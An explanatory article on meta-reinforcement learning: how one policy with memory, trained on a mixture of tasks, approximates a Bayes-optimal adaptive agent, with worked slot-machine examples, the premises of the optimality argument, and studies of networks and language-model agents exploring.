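# Policies trained on many environments as approximately Bayes-optimal adaptive agents

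## Training one policy on many tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted by a training algorithm so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the textbook case, the system trains on a single problem and becomes good at little else. Researchers can instead train one system with a memory on many related problems, and it can then often cope with a new problem of the same family after a short period of exploration. In theory, the best such system behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, judging which problem it is probably facing and revising that judgement as evidence comes in. Some people infer from this result that enough training on a broad enough range of problems would produce a system that finds out and pursues the goal of any situation it meets.

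Two groups separately published the method in its present form in November 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues described it in *RL²* as using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a fast one. In an important precursor from 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and others studied recurrent networks (neural networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next) that learned new prediction problems without any change to their parameters.

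### Tasks, mixtures and support

The environment a system acts in consists of the states that can occur, the actions available in them, and the rules, possibly random, by which an action leads from one state to the next. The reward is a number the designers assign to each step. In the mazes that Duan and colleagues used, a system gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 points for every time step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall, so one that reached the target in twenty steps scored about 0.2.

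The policy is the rule that turns what the system has seen into its next action. In practice it is a neural network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it behaves. An episode is one continuous stretch of interaction with a single environment, and the return is the total reward the policy collects over it. Designers often count later rewards less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum.

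A task is one environment together with the reward given in it, so moving the target or a wall in a maze makes a new task. The training mixture is the probability distribution from which the training program draws its tasks, for instance "a random 5×5 maze with the target in a random cell". The breadth of the mixture affects what an agent learns. According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an agent trained in one maze learns the solution to that maze, whereas an agent trained on a broad class of mazes learns a strategy for exploring new ones.

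The support of the mixture is the set of tasks to which it gives positive probability (or positive density, where tasks vary continuously). If a generator makes only 5×5 mazes and can produce any of them, its support includes every 5×5 maze, even those that never came up during training, but no 9×9 maze. The boundary is less clear when an experiment trains on a fixed list of generated tasks. Duan and colleagues generated 1,000 combinations of layout and target in advance, drew from that list throughout training, and then tested on 1,000 newly generated combinations. The test mazes were inside the generator's support but, barring coincidences, outside the list's. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) notes that training uses only samples from a mixture, so test tasks may not match the training tasks, and that the difficulty grows when the two sets of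 tasks do not share support.

### The training loop

Meta-training means training one policy with memory across many tasks, so that it adapts within an episode while its weights stay fixed. The training loop for the mazes runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a maze from the mixture. It does not tell the policy which one.
2. It resets the policy's memory to a starting value, so that nothing carries over from the previous maze.
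3. The policy acts. At each step it receives the current view, its own previous action and the reward that this action brought. It updates its memory with these and selects the next action.
4. When the episode ends, the program adds up the rewards to obtain the return.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights slightly, usually after a batch of episodes on different mazes, so that behaviour with a high return becomes more probable. The loop then starts again with a new maze.

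Duan and colleagues added one refinement to the third step. Their policy made two attempts at each maze during training, starting afresh the second time but keeping its memory, and the training algorithm maximised the total over both attempts. A policy can then profit on the second attempt from what it found on the first. (They call each attempt an episode and the pair a trial; for Wang and colleagues an episode is the whole stretch between two memory resets.)

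Written out, the quantity that the loop pushes upwards is

J(θ) = Σ p(M) · E[G | M, θ]

where θ stands for the weights, M for a task, p(M) for its probability in the training mixture and G for the return, and the sum runs over all tasks. It is an average. A policy that heads straight for the north-east corner collects a splendid return in the mazes where the target happens to be there and a poor one in the rest, and it loses on average to a policy that spends some steps looking around.

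### Learning from history

Two mazes can look identical from the starting square even though the target is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A policy that responds only to its current view must behave identically in both. To do better, it must use its history, which is everything it has observed and done in the current episode, including any rewards it is shown. Duan and colleagues argue more generally that when different tasks require different strategies, the agent has to act according to its belief about which task it is in, so training forces it to integrate the information it has received. Beck and colleagues contrast this with multi-task reinforcement learning, where the system receives a description of the task at the start and does not need to infer it.

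To test how much performance depends on the history, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each episode had two machines and 100 pulls. The trained network came close to the best known strategies, but when they removed only the reward from its inputs, performance fell to chance. Although the reward still drove the weight updates during training, without it in the history the network had no information about which machine was better.

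In a navigation experiment by Piotr Mirowski and others, the maze stayed the same and the goal moved to a random place in each episode. A network with memory needed roughly 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, showed no such improvement.

### Adapting after the weights are frozen

At the end of training, the developers can switch off the fifth step of the loop, so the weights stop changing and the policy becomes a fixed function. It can still adapt because its input is the history, which grows with every step. "Try each corridor once, then return to wherever the reward was" is also a fixed rule, yet it produces a different route in every maze. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes learning at this stage as taking place in a forward pass through the network, which takes in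 a new observation and changes its output accordingly. The changes are stored only in the memory and are erased at the next reset.

Several of the 2016 experiments show this, including one adapted from a classic study in which monkeys had to find out which of two unfamiliar objects concealed food. Wang and colleagues showed their network pairs of photographs, one of which was rewarded throughout the episode. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training. The first choice was necessarily a guess, but from the second trial onwards a successfully trained network always picked the rewarded image. With the best settings they found, only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level.

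Adapting can also involve giving up immediate reward to gain information. In another experiment, the network faced eleven slot machines and had five pulls. One machine gave 5 points and nine gave 1 point. The eleventh gave at most 1 point, but the exact amount revealed which machine gave 5. On the first pull, a blind guess among the other ten earns 1.4 points on average, while the informative machine earns only 0.55. Over all five pulls, however, using the informative machine once and then the 5-point machine earns about 20.5 points on average, against 11 for a player who tries the other machines one by one and stays with the 5-point machine once they find it. The network learned the first strategy without being programmed to explore this way, because training scored the whole episode.

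The maze results of Duan and colleagues are more uneven. On new 5×5 mazes, the policy found the target in more than 99 per cent of cases, and its average successful route shortened from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. But it occasionally searched the maze again after it had already found the target. On 9×9 mazes, which were larger than any in training, it still found the target in about 97 per cent of cases when allowed four times as many steps. The second route was at least as short as the first in 92 per cent of the small mazes, but in only 71 per cent of the large ones. The policy's ability to search carried over to the larger mazes better than its ability to use what it had found. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

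### From mazes to language-model agents

Developers now train large language models by reinforcement learning across many environments. Barber and Denain describe the process in a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, drawing on answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build environments. The model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights to reinforce whatever worked. The grader is often a set of software tests or another model with a marking scheme. Their examples of tasks include fixing a bug in a code repository, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on a replica of the Airbnb website, and building a pivot table in an imitation spreadsheet program. They caution that the industry uses its terms loosely, but "task" commonly refers to the prompt and the grader, and "environment" to the setting in which the model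 acts.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, lists about 50,000 search tasks, tens of thousands of environments for repairing software, and 1,827 environments that an automated agent synthesised. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training its coding agent in about 120,000 environments also improved performance on other types of task. *SPADE* (August 2026) describes a growing consensus that further progress depends on scaling up environments rather than on algorithms. However, *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers still typically train language agents in a narrow set of fixed environments, and that performance often collapses when the rules change.

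A language model trained this way differs from the maze policy in ways that affect how far the theory applies to it. Its history begins with a prompt that usually states the objective, so the model has less to infer about what counts as success and more about how to achieve it. The history may not include the score, which is used to update the weights in the cycle that Barber and Denain describe. The model has also learned a great deal from text before this training begins. Finally, language models are not always trained as a single policy on a single mixture of tasks. For its V4 models, DeepSeek first trained separate experts for different domains, then merged their abilities into one model by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of others.

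With these qualifications, the maze policy and the language agent raise the same question. If developers optimise such a policy very well, does it pursue goals in general, or only in the situations its training mixture covered? The objective J(θ) does not determine the answer, because a task with zero probability adds nothing to the sum, however the policy would behave on it.

The question matters for a dispute within AI safety over whether heavily trained systems will behave as maximisers once deployed, steering towards whatever outcome they treat as success, by unanticipated means if those work best. If broad training instils a general ability to find out what counts as success and bring it about, a deployed agent would carry that ability into settings where its developers never tested it, and its behaviour there would depend heavily on what it took success to be. If its competence extends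 only as far as the training mixture, an unfamiliar setting is more likely to produce clumsy behaviour, or habits borrowed from some similar-looking task, and the contents of the mixture become the main thing to scrutinise. The issue arises in ordinary use either way, because customers will give agents codebases that were not in any laboratory's training environments.

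## What a Bayes-optimal adaptive policy is

A Bayes-optimal policy achieves the highest possible average return over a mixture of tasks, with no limit on how it uses its history. The definition does not depend on the size of the network or the quality of the training algorithm, so whether training finds such a policy is a separate question. A gambling problem small enough to solve by hand shows what the policy does.

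A player has T pulls to divide between two slot machines. Machine A pays 0.6 points on every pull. Machine B is equally likely to pay 1 point on every pull or nothing on every pull, and the player can find out which only by pulling it. The problem thus contains two tasks, one for each kind of B. If only one pull remains and B is untried, the player should choose A, because B pays just 0.5 points on average. With more pulls left, trying B also gives the player information that can improve later choices.

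### Prior, posterior and the definition

The prior, p(M), is the probability of each task M before the policy has observed anything. In the example, it is 1/2 for each task. For a policy in training, the training mixture serves as the prior because it determines how often each task comes up.

The posterior, p(M | h), is the probability of each task once the history h is available. Bayes' rule gives it:

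p(M | h) = p(h | M) · p(M) / Σ p(h | M′) · p(M′)

The term p(h | M) is the probability that task M would have produced the observations and rewards in h, given the actions the policy took. The sum runs over all tasks and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. In the example, machine B always gives 1 point if it is good and never does if it is worthless, so receiving 1 point from B raises the probability that it is good from 1/2 to 1. Pulling A doesn't change the posterior, because A gives 0.6 points in both tasks.

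Evidence is usually less decisive. Suppose B paid out with probability 3/4 in one task and 1/4 in the other. A first payout from B would raise the probability that the agent is in the task with the better B from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second would raise it to 9/10.

The policy's own actions are not evidence about the task. As Ortega and colleagues explain, the agent chose them without knowing which task it was in, so only the responses to those actions carry information. A player does not, for example, learn that machine B is good by choosing it.

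With these terms, the definition is short. A Bayes-optimal policy is any policy π that maximises

Σ p(M) · E[G | M, π]

where G is the return and π may be any rule that leads from histories to actions. This is the average J(θ) from the training loop, except that the choice is no longer restricted to what one network can compute.

The definition concerns only behaviour. The rule "pull B once, stay with it if it gives a reward, otherwise switch to A" is Bayes-optimal for ten pulls, even though it involves no probabilities. Showing that a system represents a posterior internally therefore requires evidence beyond Bayes-optimal behaviour. More than one policy can also be Bayes-optimal for the same problem.

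### The Bayes-adaptive decision problem

Comparing every possible rule is feasible only in tiny problems. The standard alternative is to expand the state so that ordinary step-by-step planning applies. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who combined the environment's current state with a summary of what the past has revealed about how the environment works into a single state. Researchers now call this construction a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, developed methods for computing approximate solutions to it.

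The extended state is the pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b is the posterior over tasks, often called the belief. In a maze, s is the square the policy occupies and b gives the probability of each layout and target position. An action that moves the policy to another square changes s, and what the policy observes there can change b.

The player knows all the rules of this extended problem. The player doesn't know what machine B will pay, but does know exactly how a pull will affect the belief. With probability 1/2 the player will become certain that B is good, and with probability 1/2 certain that it is worthless. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* describes this step as turning a learning problem into a planning problem, which has a well-defined set of optimal policies. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the game theorist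 John Harsanyi used the same construction for games of incomplete information, where chance makes a hidden first move.

Planning then uses a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With n steps remaining, it reads

Vₙ(s, b) = max over a of E_b[ r + γ · Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) ]

with V₀ = 0. Here a is the action, r the reward it brings, s′ the next state and b′ the belief after updating b on what happened. The average E_b weights each task by its probability under b and, within each task, each outcome by its probability there.

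For the two machines, s never changes and γ is 1, so only the belief and the number of remaining pulls matter. Once the player knows that B is good, n pulls are worth n points. If B is worthless, they are worth 0.6n. While B is still untested, the calculation works backwards from the last pull:

- With one pull left, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, so the value is 0.6.
- With two left, pulling A first is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Pulling B first brings 2 points if B is good, and 0 + 0.6 if it is worthless, which averages 1.3.
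- With three left, pulling A first and then testing B is worth 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9, while testing B at once is worth 2.1.

In general, trying B first is worth

½ · T + ½ · 0.6(T − 1) = 0.8T − 0.3

whereas staying with A throughout is worth 0.6T. Exploring therefore pays from T = 2 onwards. With ten pulls, the values are 7.7 and 6.0.

The same equation covers both exploration and exploitation (using what the policy already knows). With ten pulls to go, testing B brings 0.5 points immediately and 7.2 on average afterwards. Pulling A once and testing B next brings 0.6 immediately and 6.9 afterwards. Testing B first therefore earns 0.1 points less now but 0.3 more later. The equation contains no separate reward for exploration. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) write in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return". By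 contrast, some algorithms add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) observe in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the early behaviour of these algorithms depends heavily on the exact size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Duff notes that the number of extended states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a small-scale application, which decides which question a language model in training should attempt next. The method solves the Bellman equation once, before training, and stores the answer as a lookup table. The paper estimates on the order of N²ᴮ belief states for B questions and N attempts. With ten attempts, that is about 10,000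 states for two questions and 10²⁰ for ten.

When a player chooses among independent slot machines and discounts later rewards at a constant rate, the best policy is to always pull the machine with the highest Gittins index, a score computed separately for each machine. Most other problems are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers use approximations.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse with it

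The average returns in the two-machine problem separate the Bayes-optimal policy from three others that people sometimes take for it.

| Policy | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task from the start | 0.80 | 1.60 | 8.0 | 80.0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.60 | 1.30 | 7.7 | 79.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.55 | 1.23 | 7.5 | 79.5 |
| Maximises only the next reward | 0.60 | 1.20 | 6.0 | 60.0 |

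**The policy that knows the task.** If someone told the player in advance whether B is good, the player would earn 10 points in one task and 6 in the other, or 8.0 on average. No policy that has to learn from its history can average more than this. Guez and colleagues point out that the best such policy can match it when, for example, the prior already gives all its probability to the true model. Otherwise, having to learn usually lowers the average, here by 0.3 points. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who loses time on the first run by accelerating and braking a few times to find out how slippery it is.

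A Bayes-optimal policy need not be the best learner in every task either. When B is worthless, a player who tests it ends up with 5.4 points, while one who never tests it gets 6.0. The test is still worthwhile because it yields 10 points in the other task.

**The policy that maximises only the next reward** starts by pulling A, because before any test A offers 0.6 points and B offers 0.5. The pull reveals nothing about B, so the comparison doesn't change and the policy pulls A forever. Looking further ahead is not enough to fix this. A planner that treats its current average estimates as the truth compares ten pulls of A at 0.6 with ten pulls of B at 0.5, and also chooses A, for a total of 6.0. It ignores that its estimates will change. Duff and Barto quote a warning from a 1965 technical report that, under this procedure, a very good policy that looks bad at first may never be tried.

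Noisy payments can trap a greedy player in the same way. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated three machines that paid out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The player initially estimated each probability at 0.5. If the 0.7 machine paid on its first two pulls, its estimate rose above 0.5 and then settled near 0.7. The estimates for the untested machines stayed at 0.5, so the player never tried them.

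William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments in clinical trials. At each decision, the player draws one task at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that task were the real one, and updates the posterior on the result. In the two-machine problem, the player draws "B is good" half the time and then tests B. Otherwise, the player pulls A, learns nothing and draws again. Over a long game, the test comes one pull late on average, and each pull of delay lowers the score by 0.2 points, which accounts for the gap between 7.7 and about 7.5.

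Thompson sampling performs far better than greedy choice over long games because it keeps testing any option that might still be best. In another example from Russo and colleagues, two machines have been pulled many times and have success rates of about 0.6 and 0.4, while a third has an estimated rate of 0.4 after only a few pulls. Thompson sampling chooses the first machine with probability 0.82, the second almost never, and the third with probability 0.18.

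But Thompson sampling never chooses an action only for the information it provides, because each action it takes is one that would be best in some task if the player already knew the task. In the eleven-machine problem that Wang and colleagues gave their network, a Thompson sampler would never pull the informative machine, because that machine never has the highest payout, and it would earn about half as much as the network's strategy. Thompson sampling also ignores how many pulls remain. In a game with a single pull, it still tests B half the time, although there is no later pull in which to use the result.

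Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid where an agent has to find a goal hidden in one of several cells. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells in an efficient order. The Thompson sampler picks a possible cell, walks straight to it, and picks another if the goal is not there, so it often crosses cells it has already checked. Over repeated attempts of 15 steps each, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as an agent that already knows where the goal is by the second attempt, while the Thompson sampler needs six attempts to reach that level.

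The training signal affects which of these policies a network learns. Ortega and colleagues show that if a network learns to predict the actions of experts who already know the task, the ideal result is a Thompson sampler. Such an expert pulls B in half of the two-machine tasks, so the best prediction for the first pull gives B a probability of 1/2. Training on total reward instead favours testing B immediately. Ortega and colleagues add that learning a Bayes-optimal policy is far harder than learning Thompson sampling, because it requires computing the total future reward of each action, assuming the best possible actions follow.

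### What the policy has to remember

A Bayes-optimal policy depends on its history, but it seldom needs all of it. Consider a coin with an unknown and fixed probability of landing heads, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After a number of flips, the probability that the next one lands heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Heads then tails and tails then heads both give 2/4. The two histories lead to the same posterior and the same later predictions, so the policy can discard the order and keep only the counts.

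Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, meaning a function of the history that keeps all the information in it about the task. A policy that stores only the summary can do as well as one that stores the full history. Ortega and colleagues picture the result as a machine that moves between states. Each state stands for one pair of counts, each flip moves the machine to another state, and heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state.

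A summary of the history can take far fewer values than the history itself. Duff and Barto describe a player who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Each flip involves a choice of coin and one of two results, so there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion. An optimal policy needs only the number of heads and tails from each coin, and after twenty flips these four counts can take only 1,771 different combinations. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) notes that counts of each machine's successes and failures are likewise enough for an optimal policy in slot-machine problems of this type. In environments where the policy moves between visible states, Guez and colleagues replace the full history with a count of how often each move led to each result.

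Which summary of the history is sufficient depends on the prior. If some of the possible coins alternated between heads and tails, the order of the flips would matter and the two counts would not be enough. In the example with machines A and B, the policy only has to remember one thing about the machines, which is whether B is untested, good or worthless. It also has to track the number of pulls left, and a policy in a maze has to track its position.

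### Optimal for a prior, a reward and a horizon

Duff defines a strategy as optimal with respect to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to encounter, so an optimal policy need not do well in every environment. Small changes to the two-machine problem show how much the optimal policy depends on that distribution, the reward and the horizon.

Suppose that B is good with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. With ten pulls, testing B is then worth 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 5.4 = 5.86, which is less than the 6.0 from machine A, so the Bayes-optimal policy never tests B. (Testing becomes worthwhile when the probability exceeds about 0.13.) In the one case in ten where B is good, the policy collects 6 points out of a possible 10 and never discovers that B is better, but it is still Bayes-optimal. If this policy then faced a series of problems in which B was good half the time, it would still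 earn 6.0 per problem, although testing B would earn 7.7 on average.

Changing the reward can also change the best policy. Suppose the prior is even again and the designers deduct 4 points for any pull that pays nothing. Testing B then averages 5.7 points over ten pulls, and the best policy avoids it. Averaging also hides risk. Without the deduction, testing B yields either 10 or 5.4 points, but only the mean of 7.7 counts under the definition. Ortega and colleagues caution that strategies trained on an expected value do not account for such variation, which makes them brittle when the model of the world is uncertain.

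The horizon determines whether the policy has time to use what it learns. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that designers can set it to cover several attempts at the same task, as Duan and colleagues did when they scored two attempts at each maze together. A search that sacrifices reward on the first attempt can then be optimal, even if it would not be for a policy scored on one attempt alone. Discounting shortens the effective horizon. If the two-machine game had no end, testing B would be worthwhile only with a discount factor γ above one third.

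## Why the best policy for a mixture of tasks is Bayes-optimal, and whether training finds it

The argument that training on a mixture of tasks produces a Bayes-optimal policy has four premises:

1. Training maximises the return averaged over the training mixture.
2. The policy receives the history but not the identity of the task.
3. The network can represent the best policy that depends only on the history.
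4. Training reaches that policy.

If all four premises hold, the policy acts Bayes-optimally on the histories it meets. Premises 1 and 2 describe how developers set up the training and are enough to prove which policy earns the most reward. Whether a real network arrives at that policy depends on premises 3 and 4, which researchers have to test case by case.

### The tasks behind a shared history

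The proof starts from the fact that, on average, training episodes with the same history come from each task in proportion to that task's posterior probability. Consider the game where machine B pays out with probability 3/4 in the first task and 1/4 in the second, and the two tasks are equally common. Suppose the training program runs 1,600 episodes with a policy that begins by pulling B twice. On average, 800 episodes come from each task, and B pays on the first pull in 600 episodes of the first task and 200 of the second. Three quarters of the 800 episodes with the history "B paid once" therefore come from the first task. B pays again in 450 of those 600 episodes and 50 of those 200, so 9/10 of the episodes with two payouts come from the first task. These proportions, 3/4 and 9/10, are the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, although the training program only drew tasks and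 ran them.

The same holds for any mixture. When a policy π acts in task M, the probability of a history h is a product of two kinds of factors:

p(h | M, π) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) · Π p(oₜ | M, hₜ, aₜ)

The first product covers the policy's choices, where hₜ is the history before step t and aₜ the action. The second covers the environment's responses oₜ, including rewards. Among all episodes with history h, the share that comes from task M is

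p(M) · p(h | M, π) / Σ p(M′) · p(h | M′, π)

By premise 2, the policy's choices depend only on the history, so the first product is the same for every task and cancels. This leaves Bayes' rule for the posterior p(M | h).

The cancellation would fail if whoever chose the actions knew the task. Ortega and colleagues therefore draw the actions from the learner's own policy, even in the version of their method where an expert who knows the task supplies the correct answers. The memory reset matters for the same reason.

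The second half of the proof turns these proportions into a policy. Once the policy has reached history h, it cannot tell the episodes that share h apart, so whatever it does next applies to all of them. An action a therefore earns, on average,

Σ p(M | h) · E[return still to come | M, h, a]

Choosing the action with the highest average return at each history, from the last step backwards, amounts to solving the Bellman equation for the extended state (s, b), so the policy that maximises the average return J(θ) is the Bayes-optimal one. Taking a worse action at any history the policy reaches lowers J(θ), but what it would do at histories it never reaches has no effect. For example, a policy that always tests B first never produces a history that begins with A, so its score doesn't depend on what it would do after one.

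Ortega and colleagues call training episodes of this kind Bayes-filtered data. The network only has to fit the response that works best, on average, after each history, so it never has to compute a posterior. In their words, this turns probabilistic inference into curve fitting. The heavy computation takes place during training.

They work out the simplest case with a network that predicts instead of acting. The network assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. The best forecast is the average of the forecasts for the individual tasks, weighted by each task's posterior probability. To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence. They then plotted the network's memory states, which formed a grid much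 like the theoretical grid of heads and tails counts.

In a bandit or a maze, the training data depend on what the policy does, which adds a difficulty that prediction lacks. A network's forecasts don't affect how a coin lands, so its training data are right from the start. But a policy can learn the value of testing machine B only from episodes in which it tests B and then uses the result well. Ortega and colleagues therefore start with a random policy and gradually make it more deterministic, so that it tries many inferior actions before settling on its choices.

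### Networks compared with the exact optimum

Mikulik and colleagues ran the founding experiment on premises 3 and 4. They chose ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with two machines because they could calculate the optimal behaviour for each exactly. Every episode lasted 20 steps. In one prediction task, the program drew a coin with a random bias, and the network gave a probability for heads before each flip. For the bandits, they calculated the optimal play from Gittins indices. They trained ten LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a widely used recurrent design) on each task, starting from different random weights. Training lasted 10 million steps for the prediction tasks and 100 million for the bandits.

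For prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities diverged from the optimal ones. For bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, they compared the rewards that the network and the optimal player collected. By both measures, the trained networks were nearly indistinguishable from the optimum over 500 test episodes. The ten runs behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. They mastered some parts of the episode sooner than others.

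The researchers also compared the two agents' internal states. An optimal coin predictor stores two numbers, while the network's memory held 64. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the optimal agent's state. When the optimal agent continued from the translated state, its output closely matched the first network's. When they translated the optimal agent's state into the network's memory instead, the outputs did not always match.

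Their explanation is that the network keeps unnecessary distinctions. It may store two coin sequences with the same counts of heads and tails as different states, so one pair of counts can correspond to several states in its memory. Training doesn't remove this redundancy because the score depends only on the outputs.

The good match in the other direction is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the bandits, because the memories of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large network with random weights gives almost every history its own memory state, from which a translator can recover the counts. Finding the posterior in a network's memory therefore does not show that training put it there, and the behavioural results are stronger evidence.

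A later study, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), uses the same translation test to compare ordinary meta-trained networks with networks also trained to make predictions. As its title indicates, it concludes that the added training helps networks represent Bayes-optimal beliefs. If so, training on reward alone leaves a network's internal states further from those beliefs than they could be, even when the network behaves well.

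Mikulik and colleagues conclude that training produces a Bayes-optimal policy if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They write that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. Their comparison would also be harder there, because it needs sample histories that cover enough of what an agent could experience. Even premise 1 was only approximately true of their bandit runs, since the training objective contained a small extra term for the randomness of the policy. The experiment shows that the premises can hold at the same time in games with two actions and 20 steps, after training on 100 million steps.

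### Memory, size and architecture

The same researchers deliberately made premise 3 fail by replacing the recurrent network with one that received only a window of the most recent steps. With a short window, performance fell dramatically. Lengthening the window to the whole episode restored performance almost completely in some tasks, but in others it levelled off below that of the recurrent network.

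A task requires less memory when many histories require the same response. Ortega and colleagues note that in the worst case no two histories are interchangeable, so the number of separate responses a network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They also note that a network's response to a combination of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises. Episodes longer than those in training are especially likely to produce such combinations.

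*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) examines when agents explore without a separate reward for exploring. In a game with three slot machines that stayed the same for a stretch of episodes, the trained agent earned more than Thompson sampling. It stopped exploring when its memory fell below a critical size, and its performance dropped sharply when the machines changed too often. The theory predicts these last two results, because information has no value to an agent that will forget it or never use it again. The theory does not predict that the agent would keep exploring, with no appreciable loss of performance, even when training gave no weight to rewards in later episodes. Some of the exploration must therefore have come from something other than the long-term return, perhaps the network's inductive bias.

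A network that can represent the best policy may still be hard to train. Mikulik and colleagues found that layers of three units were in principle wide enough for their prediction tasks, but they used layers of 32 because the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less steadily. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports a similar effect. In many tasks the order of past experiences carries no information about the task, and a network that ignores order can represent the optimal policy. Beck nevertheless got more robust results by letting order matter in a controlled way. The less restricted network could also represent certain inferior policies, which helped training reach the optimal one.

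### When exploring earns nothing yet

Some tasks have no such stepping stones. Beck illustrates this with the example of a robot chef that has to work in unfamiliar kitchens and is rewarded only for producing a meal. Finding the ingredients earns it nothing until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it has found them, so training may improve neither skill.

A two-step game shows how this can trap a policy. In the first step, the policy either collects 0.2 points or looks behind two doors to see which one hides a prize. In the second, it opens a door and earns 1 point if the prize is there. The best policy looks and then opens the right door, earning 1 point. Collecting the 0.2 points and then guessing earns 0.7 points on average.

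Let q be the probability that the policy looks, and u the probability that it opens the right door after looking. An untrained policy ignores what it saw, so u starts at 1/2. The average return is

q · u + (1 − q) · 0.7 = 0.7 + q(u − 0.7)

Looking more often raises the score only if u is above 0.7, so training lowers q at first. Raising u increases the score in proportion to q, so the less often the policy looks, the more slowly it learns to use what it sees. If training changes q and u at rates proportional to these effects, a policy that initially looks in more than a fifth of episodes reaches the optimum. One that initially looks in fewer eventually stops looking and stays at 0.7 points, because u can't improve once q is zero.

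Only premise 4 fails here. The network can represent the best policy, and that policy scores highest on the objective, but every small change to the current policy lowers its score, so more training of the same kind does not help.

Beck reviews several remedies. E-RL² ignores the rewards from the first few episodes when it updates the weights. In the game with the doors, this would remove the 0.2 points from the calculation, and looking would be worthwhile as soon as u exceeded 1/2. Other methods add a reward for reducing uncertainty about the task, or for reaching unfamiliar combinations of situation and belief. Others build in a version of Thompson sampling, so that the policy does not have to learn to explore on its own.

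All of these methods make premise 4 more plausible but partly abandon premise 1. They don't simply maximise the average return, so the policy they favour may no longer be Bayes-optimal. If the first step in the game offered 0.6 points instead of 0.2, the best policy would collect them and guess, for an average of 1.1 points. Training that ignored those points would still teach the policy to look. Beck makes the same objection to rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty, which can lead it to explore more than the task requires.

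### Whether language-model agents explore well

Language models are harder to test because nobody can calculate the optimal behaviour for most of their tasks. Researchers have therefore given them slot-machine problems described in words, or compared differently trained agents with one another.

Language models without special training tend to explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that favours options with high or still uncertain payoffs, tried both peers and then mostly chose the better one. All the language-model agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it almost to the end, and in many runs it was the worse peer. A Bayes-optimal player can also end up with the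 wrong option after an unlucky start, but with more than 40 rounds left, testing the other peer a few more times would lose little reward compared with what it could gain.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar behaviour with two slot machines. In one version both machines paid out with probability 0.25, and in the other the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.25. The models learned slowly from results and chose almost deterministically in both versions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed how the behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy. When the machines were equal, every choice had the same expected payout, so the rigidity is visible in the models' choices but not in their earnings.

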